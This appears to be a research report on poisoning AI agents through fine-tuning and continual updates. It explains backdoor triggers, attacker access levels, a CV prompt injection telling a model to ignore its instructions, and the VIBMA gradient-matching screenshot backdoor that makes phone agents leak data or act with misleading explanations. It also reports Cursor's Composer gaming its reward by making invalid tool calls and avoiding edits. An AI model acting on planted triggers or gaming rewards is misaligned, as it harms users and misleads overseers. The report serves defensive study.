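# Data poisoning of AI agents through fine-tuning and continual updates

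## Fine-tuning, continual learning and data poisoning explained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Such attacks are older than language models. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces them to 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that wrote signatures for computer worms; attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. This report covers the poisoning of AI agents. Developers often keep training agents after release, sometimes on a small set of examples from one application and sometimes on data that keeps arriving from users and websites. Some of that data can come from an attacker, and the developer does not know which examples those are.

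### How developers train agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, a browser, a phone screen or code, as well as writing text. Most agents consist of a large language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model an observation, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The model produces an action, such as a click or a search, and the program carries it out and returns the result as the next observation. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on agent training, represents the agent as a policy π that maps an observation o to a probability distribution over actions.

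A trace records one run through that loop as a sequence of pairs (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂) and so on up to the last step. An agent that buys a phone case might leave a trace of six pairs, the first being the shop's home page and a typed search, and the last being the order form and a final click. Developers pay people to produce traces, take them from vendors and public repositories, or record a strong "teacher" model doing tasks. Using a teacher is cheaper than paying people, and Boisvert and colleagues describe a growing shift towards it.

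Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs each input x with the output y that the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in y given the input and the tokens before it. For an agent, x is what it had seen up to some step and y is the recorded action. Because the objective is only to imitate, training makes the recorded action more likely even if it sends a customer's address to a stranger's server.

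In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a program that checks whether the task succeeded, or from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. Either way, each attempt provides little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that it provides roughly one bit, whereas the information in supervised training grows with the number of tokens. On that estimate, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits. An attacker who tampers with ratings presumably faces the same limit, because a dishonest rating can only make something the model already produced more or less likely, while a forged trace specifies the desired action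 token by token.

### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the weights at their current values and learning a small correction. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. The two matrices form an adapter of rank r. B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins.

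A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and A has the same number, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The savings in storage can be even larger, because a developer doesn't have to adapt every matrix. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing the base model and a hundred adapters therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Files this small make it practical for a company to keep one adapter per app or per customer.

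An adapter can have a large effect even though it has few trained parameters. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so the adapter can shift every entry of the matrix, though not each one independently. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. An adapter's small size is therefore no reason to expect protection from poisoning, since an adapter with room for a thousand clean examples probably also has room for twenty poisoned ones mixed in with them.

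### Continual learning, forgetting and replay

Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly as new data or tasks arrive, while trying to keep what it already knows. Some companies do this after releasing a product, using data from its users. The difficulty is forgetting, because training overwrites old abilities when the objective covers only the new examples. Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability, and most methods trade some of one for the other.

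Even a single short round of fine-tuning can reduce a model's general ability. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with LoRA adapters, training each adapter on 1,000 examples of one task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. The average score on six benchmarks of general ability fell by 15.4 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score before fine-tuning.

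The classic remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the developer mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new update. Most open models' original training data is not public, so Riemer and colleagues used ordinary web text instead. One replay example for every new example cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 5.4, with almost no effect on how well the models learned the new task. When they also penalised the model for drifting from its original output probabilities, forgetting fell to about zero, but the gain on the new task shrank from 2.5 points to 1.5 at that setting.

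A language model can also write its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a tiny model four tasks in a row: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned new ones. When the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each update and also trained on them, it forgot nothing. They also got the method to work on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Riemer and colleagues had also tried self-generated replay, but it didn't help much because their models' text wasn't varied enough, so the result may depend on how the samples are drawn.

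The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) sorts the methods for language models into replay, penalties on change, and added modules such as a separate LoRA adapter for each task. When modules are added, the original weights are usually frozen so that training cannot overwrite them. Experiments disagree on how well this prevents forgetting in practice. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, a small older language model, was trained on one task after another. Full fine-tuning produced 19.9% forgetting and LoRA only 0.6%, though LoRA finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Marek and colleagues got the opposite result on a 205-million-parameter model, where LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning and also learned less. The results may differ partly because the BERT experiment measured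 forgetting on earlier fine-tuning tasks, while Marek and colleagues measured it on the text from the model's original training.

The model learns an attacker's planted behaviour as it learns any other, so later clean training may erase it. However, the model could relearn it from poisoned examples in a replay store. LoRA training also often leaves in place a planted behaviour that full fine-tuning would overwrite, according to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026).

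### Poison that degrades and poison that hides

Suppose a developer's training set has N examples and an attacker controls P of them. P is the poison count and P/N the poison rate. With 1,000 traces, 20 of them poisoned, the rate is 2%. (Which of the two numbers decides whether an attack works is a separate question, with a somewhat surprising answer.) Training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over the whole set:

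L = (1/N) × (sum of losses on the N − P clean examples + sum of losses on the P poisoned examples)

The developer sees one dataset, and the training algorithm treats every example in it alike.

The effect depends on whether the two sums conflict. If the poison pairs ordinary inputs with wrong outputs, it contradicts the clean examples and the model performs worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, the attackers filled spam with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Ordinary performance measures usually reveal these attacks because accuracy drops.

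A backdoor avoids the conflict because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. Only the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so the model can fit both them and the clean examples by doing what the attacker wants when the trigger is present and behaving normally otherwise. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration in neural networks. One of its models, trained to classify US street signs, classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a certain sticker was on it. The model's accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

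Gu and colleagues assumed that the customer tests the model on private images and rejects it if accuracy falls below a set threshold. The backdoored model passes because none of those images shows the sticker. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because the customer would have to test the trigger itself, or something very close to it, and only the attacker knows what it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the usual evaluations of language models.

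Researchers therefore report two numbers. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Here is a made-up test of a shopping agent on ten tasks, where the attacker wants the customer's address:

| Test tasks | Agent completes the order | Agent leaks the address |
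|---|---|---|
| 6 without the trigger | 5 | 0 |
| 4 with the trigger | 3 | 3 |

Clean performance is 5/6, or 83%. The attack success rate is 3/4, or 75%, excluding the six tasks without a trigger because they don't test whether the backdoor works. A developer who runs only those six sees one failure and no leaks. The second row shows another problem specific to agents, which can finish the order and leak the address in the same run, so a completed task is no evidence of good behaviour.

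Two other common measures are persistence and the false-positive rate. Persistence is how much of the backdoor's success remains after later training on clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) measures it simply as the attack success rate after that training, so if the shopping agent still leaks in two of the four triggered tasks, the figure is 50%. The false-positive rate applies to defences and is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. It becomes a problem when poison is rare. Given the 1,000 traces above, a detector that caught all 20 poisoned ones at a false-positive rate of 5% would also flag 49 clean ones, so most of the 69 traces sent for review would be harmless.

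### What access the attacker has

Attack success rates mean little without knowing what the attacker had to control. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of access are:

1. Rating answers. The attacker is one of the people whose ratings or preferences feed the training, and judges outputs without writing them.
2. Placing content where the agent will meet it. The attacker edits a web page or a tool's output and waits for an agent to read it while the developer is collecting traces.
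3. Supplying training examples. The attacker poses as a data vendor or contributor and writes both the observation and the action.
4. Supplying the starting model. The attacker publishes a model with the backdoor already in its weights, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data.
5. Controlling the training run. The attacker does the training on the customer's behalf and can change the data, the loss function or the weights themselves.

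Each of the cases below fits somewhere on this list, which is ordered by how much control the attacker has over the result, not by how hard the access is to get. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository, while getting examples into a company's private fine-tuning set may take a job with one of its contractors. Souly and colleagues note that the practical feasibility of that second route has been studied less. Fendley and colleagues separate data poisoning, where the victim trains the model with its own procedure, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. Some papers use "poisoning" for both, which makes their results easy to misread.

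NIST points out that a backdoor attack usually requires the attacker to control some of the model's input during use as well as some of its training, because someone has to present the trigger. To trigger a backdoor in a face-recognition system, the attacker might have to wear a particular pair of sunglasses, but posting a web page may be enough to trigger one in an agent that browses the open web.

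### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection also relies on a model reading hostile text, but it involves no training. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because a language model does not firmly separate instructions from data; it predicts the next token from all the text before it.

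A prompt injection affects a model only during the session in which the model reads it. Once a recruiter deletes a CV that contains an injection, the model assesses the next applicant normally, because its weights never changed. Poisoning does change the weights, so deleting the poisoned data after training doesn't undo the damage. The developer has to retrain the model or go back to an older version.

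A prompt injection can, however, become data poisoning. If a teacher agent obeys instructions on a hostile page while collecting traces, the trace of that mistake goes into the training set. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The student model learns the attacker's action during normal training and is then more likely to repeat it when similar trigger text appears.

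## How agents in use are updated

Most AI agents in use run on a model whose weights the agent's developer never changes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in production or in a pilot. Fourteen used an off-the-shelf model without further training. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for some business clients. One used a model trained with reinforcement learning for scientific discovery. These shares are rough, since the researchers started with their own professional contacts when looking for teams and finished collecting data in November 2025.

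The teams explained that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. Two large vendors have since been withdrawing the easiest ways to do it. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Apple dropped support for app-specific adapters in its latest operating systems. Meanwhile Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent on what users do and can release new weights several times a day. So continual updating does happen but is uncommon, and the best-documented example, Cursor, has an enormous amount of traffic.

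### Why some developers update anyway

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in user requests, tool definitions and environments as reasons to keep adapting an agent after release. For example, an agent that learned to book travel through one version of an app may fail when the next version moves the payment form.

General models also lack knowledge of private workflows. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed always fine-tune, because knowledge of a particular business improves the results. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains on real sessions because it can simulate a computer running code fairly well but not the person directing the agent.

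Adapters have reduced the storage and memory needed for fine-tuning. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, one of its adapters takes up about 160 megabytes, and a developer can train it on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with a specialised adapter can also respond faster because it needs a shorter prompt. Speed may be an underrated reason to fine-tune. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, four had a firm limit on response time, and three of those four had tuned their model's weights.

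Developers often can't go back to older data, either. One team in the interviews, whose agent handles medical records, has a contract that stops its model provider from training on user data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training server usually has no access to the user's environment, only to recordings of what happened there. Some kinds of reinforcement learning also need data from the current version of the model, so Cursor's records become outdated soon after each release. Updates therefore tend to use recent examples, and the developer may have few older ones to compare them with.

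### Cursor's coding models

Cursor trains two models on live use. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) describe training Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. The training cut the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for this kind of updating, puts the cycle of releasing a model and collecting data for the next update at 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per cycle, so an attacker who made 1,000 requests in a cycle would account for at most 0.004% of them.

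Cursor's agent, Composer, edits files, runs commands and searches the web. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued the pretraining on mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

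Developers start from someone else's weights often enough that *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats the practice as a security problem in its own right. Its examples include Composer 2 and WebRL, a project that turned Meta's Llama models into web agents. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing its coding knowledge, state tracking and ability to predict Cursor's own code, and considering how efficiently it would run. Those tests probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, though nothing suggests that Kimi contains one.

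Cursor also trains Composer during live use. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of those interactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after live training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

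The release tests include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. Outsiders therefore have no obvious way to plant tasks in it, but its tasks are also unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

Any user whose sessions enter the loop can influence the rewards, and anyone who writes a file or web page that Composer reads can do so less directly. Their influence is limited because a user's reaction works like a rating and is one of a great many. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each version would presumably learn from far fewer people, so one dishonest user would have more influence.

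Training on live feedback can produce unwanted behaviour even without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer was never penalised for them and began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward. An attacker who discovered a flaw like these could perhaps exploit it too.

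### Apple's app adapters

Apple's adapters were a clear case of app-specific adaptation, which is fine-tuning on examples from one or a few applications. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the company's technical report, describes how developers could use the model built into Apple's devices, have it call tools, and train LoRA adapters for it.

Apple estimated that a developer would need 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Each example paired a prompt with the desired response, and the prompts could come from the developer, the app's users, or both. A user who supplies only prompts has limited influence as long as the developer decides on the responses. If the developer reuses users' corrections as responses, users control both the prompt and the response. Each example in a set of 100 is 1% of the data, a far larger share than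 any single Cursor user is likely to have.

Developers had to train a new adapter for each version of Apple's system model. They also had to request Apple's permission before deploying adapters in an app, but they were responsible for testing the adapters themselves. Apple suggested comparing outputs with a target dataset, having people or a larger model grade the outputs, and evaluating safety.

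In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer with adapters in several apps asked for a toolkit for OS 27 and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that release. The last toolkit works only with the version 26 systems.

### Prototypes that learn from each session

Several research systems go further than Cursor by learning from the content of what users and tools send back. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that trains a personal agent while people use it. After each action, a judge model reads what came next, such as the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen, and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses the correction into a short hint.

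The agent's own model, with the hint added to its prompt, then acts as the teacher. Training moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's probabilities, one token at a time. The push on a candidate token v depends on the difference

Δ(v) = log P(v | prompt + hint) − log P(v | prompt)

which the system cuts off at −1 and +1 in the personal-agent tests. Only the four tokens that the model already considers most likely take part.

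A hint is much more useful to an attacker than a rating because it gives guidance on every token of the answer. Someone can therefore gain some of the power of a person who writes training examples only by replying to the agent. Wang and colleagues added the cut-off to keep training stable, but the cut-off and the restriction to four likely tokens probably also limit how far one malicious hint can move the model.

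The agent trained after every 16 samples, so each sample made up 6.25% of an update. Several people can share one model, which speeds up learning. With three simulated users, the model learned each one's preferences after an average of 10.3 sessions when they shared it and 15.0 when each had their own. But sharing also means that one user's replies can change the answers others receive. A user can avoid this by running everything on their own server, as Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* notes, though the agent would still read other people's files and web pages. The system has separate components for serving the model, hosting environments, judging and training, but none for testing new weights before they go live.

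Fallah and colleagues' CLaaS, short for continual learning as a service, trains a LoRA adapter on live sessions and loads each new version into the running model. Because data is scarce, it stores recent sessions so that it can learn from each one several times, and it soon drops old ones. With the best training method, a session could stay in the store for up to 50 updates, so a poisoned session would have up to 50 chances to enter a training batch. The published algorithm does not test a new adapter before loading it.

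In the experiment, a second model played an attacker that tried to persuade an agent based on Qwen3-8B to break its rules, and an automatic checker rewarded the agent for keeping them. After training on 100 of these scenarios, the agent kept its rules 75.2% of the time, up from 27.2%. So hostile messages in the training data don't necessarily poison an update. However, the attacker here did not control the rewards, and a system that takes its rewards from users lacks that protection.

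Dong and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, updated a model using written advice instead of rewards. The model reads recordings of its earlier sessions, along with its previous advice, and writes general advice. The researchers then train it to behave as if that advice were in its prompt, and the updated model goes back to users to collect more recordings. One round takes 20 or 100 training steps. They tested the method on two text-based puzzle games, in which the game program supplied all the feedback.

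On the open web, part of that feedback could come from a hostile page. The method pairs lessons with recordings at random, so it could apply one false lesson to many other sessions. The server can't test a lesson by repeating the session because it has no access to the user's environment. The method also sends users the model from the last training step, without choosing among candidate versions.

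Commercial services that fall between these prototypes and Cursor's in-house system are starting to appear. Ronak Malde, founder of the startup Trajectory, described his company's platform in a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). The platform collects traces from real use, trains on them, deploys the result and provides a control panel for overseeing the process. Malde named Harvey, Decagon and Rogo as early-access customers. He called the field's current state pseudo-continual because data keeps arriving but training still runs in offline batches.

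### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should keep learning whenever it receives a usable reward signal. They criticize what they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped too far. They start from the premise that the real world is more complex than any agent can represent or explore before release, so no fixed policy available to the agent is best in every situation.

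The world keeps changing while an agent is in use. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, the developer's goals change, and new situations arise. If a reward signal measures how well the agent is performing, an agent that keeps learning from it should outperform one that stops. There are exceptions, such as a checkers program that has already solved the game.

Their two main examples of success are Cursor Tab and Lyft. Since 2021, Lyft has matched drivers with riders using a system that learns from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next one. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Before the global launch, it alternated between policies in live use to measure their effects. Both companies get a very large number of simple outcomes to learn from, such as an accepted suggestion or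 a completed ride. Many agents don't have this kind of feedback. Pan and colleagues mention insurance agents that learn whether they were right only much later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

One objection is that periodic retraining already counts as adaptation. Behdin and colleagues partly agree, but say that people then decide when the agent learns, and that its performance declines between retrainings. Another objection is that developers can test a fixed model much more thoroughly than one that keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world around it changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy.

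Continual updating is a reasonable way to handle drift but a weak defense against poisoning. The paper limits its claim to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", a condition that an attacker tries to break. The pause between scheduled retrainings, which the paper counts as lost performance, also gives a developer time to inspect the data.

### Updating an agent without training it

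A developer can also update an agent without changing its weights, for example by rewriting its prompt or letting it save procedures that worked (often called skills) or notes about its users. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, counts this as continual learning too.

It is unclear how much weight training adds to this. Wang and colleagues compared their weight-training method with two memory tools, Mem0 and Cognee. When each simulated user had a separate model, the memory tools each needed 15.1 sessions to learn the user's preferences, and weight training needed 15.0. Weight training was clearly faster only when users shared a model, needing 10.3 sessions compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for the memory tools. But in Fallah and colleagues' test against an adaptive attacker, adding past examples to the prompt didn't help. The agent kept its rules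 24.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% without any adaptation. Notes may be enough to learn a person's tastes but not to make harder changes in behaviour.

Attackers can also poison notes and skills. But a developer can read and delete a suspicious note, which is much harder to do with a change spread across a model's weights.

### Where outside data enters

The table lists the points where outside data enters these systems, including the collected traces that many developers use to train web and tool agents.

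| Entry point | Who can influence it | Example | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party base model | The model's publisher | Composer 2, WebRL | When the developer adopts the model |
| Examples from one app | The developer, and sometimes the app's users | Apple's adapters (no longer supported from OS 27) | At each new adapter |
| Collected traces | Data vendors, and owners of the sites a teacher agent visits | Web and tool agents | At each fine-tuning run |
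| Accepted, rejected or kept edits | Any user | Cursor Tab, Composer | After 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, about 5 for Composer |
| Written replies and corrections | Anyone who uses the shared model | OpenClaw-RL (prototype) | After every 16 samples |
| Tool outputs, files and web pages | Whoever writes what the agent reads | OpenClaw-RL, Online Experiential Learning (prototypes) | After 16 samples, or at each training round |
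| Stored sessions | Anyone who influenced a recent session | CLaaS (prototype) | Over up to 50 updates |
| Prompts, notes and skills | Users, and whoever writes what the agent reads | Agents with fixed weights | As soon as the agent uses them |

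## A phone agent fine-tuned on screenshots from a few apps

Many phone agents work from screenshots. They use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model receives a screenshot and the user's instruction, and returns an action, such as tapping a button, with a short explanation. Each training example therefore consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the correct output.

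Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Hijack*, planted backdoors in phone agents by changing only the screenshots. The paper calls the attack both GHOST and VIBMA. The name VIBMA is harder to confuse with AgentGhost, a different attack described below. The paper presents fine-tuning on a mix of clean and poisoned examples as a realistic scenario, "as in continual learning or lightweight app-specific adaptation". The attack succeeds in most of the paper's tests, but they resemble continual learning and app-specific adaptation less closely than the quotation suggests.

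### Altered pictures with correct labels

The attacker in this study contributes training examples, for instance through public feedback or crowdsourcing, but has no control over the training itself. To poison a genuine example, the attacker changes each colour value in the screenshot by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see, and leaves the instruction and the correct output unchanged. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. A reviewer who checks whether the recorded action suits the screen and the instruction will find nothing wrong.

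The poisoned screenshots don't contain the trigger either, so a developer who searched the training set for odd patches would find none. In BadNets, the attacker put the sticker on the training images and gave them a false label. With VIBMA, the trigger first appears when someone uses the finished agent. It can be a small patch near the bottom of the screen, a ball that hovers anywhere on it, or a faint picture blended into the screenshot.

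Wang and colleagues gave the attacker four goals. In the mildest, "benign misactivation", the agent opens an app when the user asked it to close something. In a "privacy violation", it takes a photo when the user wanted something harmless, such as the calendar. In a "malicious hijack", it phones one of the user's contacts although the user has refused. In the hardest, "policy shift", the user only asks what is on the screen, but the agent takes an action nobody requested and gives a misleading explanation for it.

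### The two-level problem

The attacker has to choose pixel changes now that will have the right effect after someone else's training run. Wang and colleagues write this as one minimisation inside another. The developer's problem is the inner one:

θ(δ) = the weights θ that minimise (1/N) × the sum over all N examples of loss(f_θ(Iⱼ + δⱼ, Tⱼ), yⱼ)

Here f_θ is the agent with weights θ, Iⱼ is a screenshot, Tⱼ the instruction, yⱼ the correct output and δⱼ the change to the pixels, which is zero for every clean example. The attacker's problem is the outer one:

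choose δ, within the limit on pixel changes, to minimise loss(f_θ(δ)(I\*, T\*), y\*)

I\* is a screenshot that shows the trigger, T\* is an instruction and y\* is the output the attacker wants. The attacker never edits the model's weights, θ, directly. The weights depend on the attacker's changes to the screenshots, δ, only because the developer trains on the altered screenshots.

Solving this exactly would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to fully fine-tune a copy of the model to test each set of pixel changes.

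### Why matching gradients can replace control of training

VIBMA takes a shortcut from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020), an attack on image classifiers. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. An attacker who controlled the training would simply add the triggered screenshot with the malicious output and follow its gradient, g\*. The attacker can't do that, but the poisoned examples will be in the developer's training set and will contribute a gradient of their own. Call their average gradient g_p. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

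L_align = 1 − cos(g\*, g_p)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the developer takes a small step of size η against g_p. The loss on the attacker's target then changes by approximately

−η × (g\* · g_p) = −η × |g\*| × |g_p| × cos(g\*, g_p)

If the cosine is close to 1, a training step that makes the model better at the harmless-looking examples also makes it better at the malicious one. The developer can therefore train the model to do what the attacker wants without ever seeing the malicious example.

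A toy model with two weights shows the effect of the poison rate. Let g\* = (3, 4) and g_p = (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so L_align is 0.04, and a step of size 0.01 on the poisoned examples alone lowers the target loss by about 0.24. If 80% of the data is clean, with an average gradient of (4, −3), at right angles to g\*, the gradient of the whole mixture is (4, −1.8). The same step then lowers the target loss by 0.048, a fifth as much. These smaller reductions can still add up over many steps, as long as the clean examples don't raise the target loss.

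The approximation has limits. Wang and colleagues compute the gradients on the model as it is before fine-tuning, so the match may get worse as the weights move. An imperfect match can be enough, since Geiping got the method to work on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection. But Geiping's aim was also narrower, namely to make the network misclassify a particular unmodified image. VIBMA's objective contains a single triggered screenshot too, and yet the backdoor has to work on any screen where the trigger appears. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that, so the case for it rests on the experiments. (Other attackers align gradients for a different purpose, to make a backdoor survive later training.)

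The published algorithm samples the screenshots to alter from the clean data and sets no condition on their correct outputs. If none of the altered examples records a phone call, the backdoor ties the trigger to an action that no poisoned example contains. It would be surprising if faint pixel changes could do this, so an independent replication would be useful.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues attacked three agents, LLaVA-Mobile, MiniGPT4-Mobile and VisualGLM-Mobile, all built on vision-language models from 2022 or 2023. The data came from RICO, a public collection of over 66,000 screens from 9,300 Android apps, and AITW, a public collection of over 700,000 recorded sessions with written instructions. RICO has no instructions, so they had a language model such as GPT-4 write them, and inferred the correct actions by matching the instructions to parts of the screen. They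 fine-tuned the agents with LoRA adapters for ten passes through the data, normally at a poison rate of 20%.

These are the results for the hovering ball. Without poisoning, clean performance was 98.26% on RICO and 93.33% on AITW.

| Attacker's goal | Success, RICO | Clean performance, RICO | Success, AITW | Clean performance, AITW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign misactivation | 94.67% | 95.85% | 89.46% | 91.36% |
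| Privacy violation | 87.45% | 91.90% | 86.17% | 90.20% |
| Malicious hijack | 82.89% | 90.55% | 82.56% | 89.63% |
| Policy shift | 79.03% | 86.32% | 72.86% | 70.44% |

The highest success rate in the study, the 94.67% in the first row, was for the least harmful goal. The attack also becomes easier to notice as the goal gets more ambitious. The largest drop in clean performance came with the blended picture and a policy shift on AITW, where it fell to 68.99%, about 24 points below the unpoisoned agent. Almost any test before release would reveal a drop that large. A loss of two or three points might go unnoticed, although even this is more than the BadNets street-sign model lost.

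The attack also worked on other apps and models. Across six real Android apps, including WhatsApp, Google Maps and Amazon, the average success rate was 91.05% for the patch, 86.26% for the ball and 87.50% for the blended picture. The averages across the three agents were within about one point of these figures.

With the hovering ball, the attack succeeded 80.49% of the time at a poison rate of 10% and 87.37% at 20%. Higher rates barely changed attack success (88.85% at 30% and 87.36% at 50%), but clean performance fell from 93.88% at a 20% poison rate to 89.60% at 50%. The limit on pixel changes had a larger effect. Halving it from 8 to 4 lowered attack success to 75.29%, while doubling it to 16 raised attack success to 92.18% but lowered clean performance to 88.64%.

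Differences of a few points may mean little. The appendix lists the default setting as LLaVA-Mobile, RICO, the hovering ball and the malicious hijack. This combination has a success rate of 82.89% in the breakdown by goal, but the default setting has a rate of 87.37% in the tests of poison rate. If both used the same settings, results can differ by 4.5 points for no stated reason, and we can't conclude anything from the order of the results at poison rates of 20%, 30% and 50%.

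### How realistic the setting is

Since VIBMA computes gradients from the model's weights, the attacker needs a copy of the model that the developer is going to fine-tune. Wang and colleagues also write that the attack needs no access to model internals, which seems inconsistent with this method. An attacker can download the right model if the developer fine-tunes a popular open model as published. That wouldn't work against Cursor, which continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining privately before fine-tuning it. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker and developer have the same base model, so their results don't show whether poison made with one model works on a closely related one.

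The attacker also needs a large share of the data. The lowest poison rate tested was 10%. At the sizes Apple suggested for its adapters, that would be 10 to 100 screenshots for a basic task, which one busy contributor could supply, and over 500 for a complex one. The paper does not give the size of its fine-tuning sets, so readers can't convert its rates into counts. It matters a great deal whether the attack's success depends on the rate or the number of poisoned screenshots.

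Someone also has to put the trigger on the user's screen. The paper's attacker has no control over what the agent sees in use, so this step is unexplained. A picture in a feed or a shop listing might be enough to display the small patch. A ball that floats above other apps presumably requires software on the phone, and an attacker who can install that has simpler options than poisoning.

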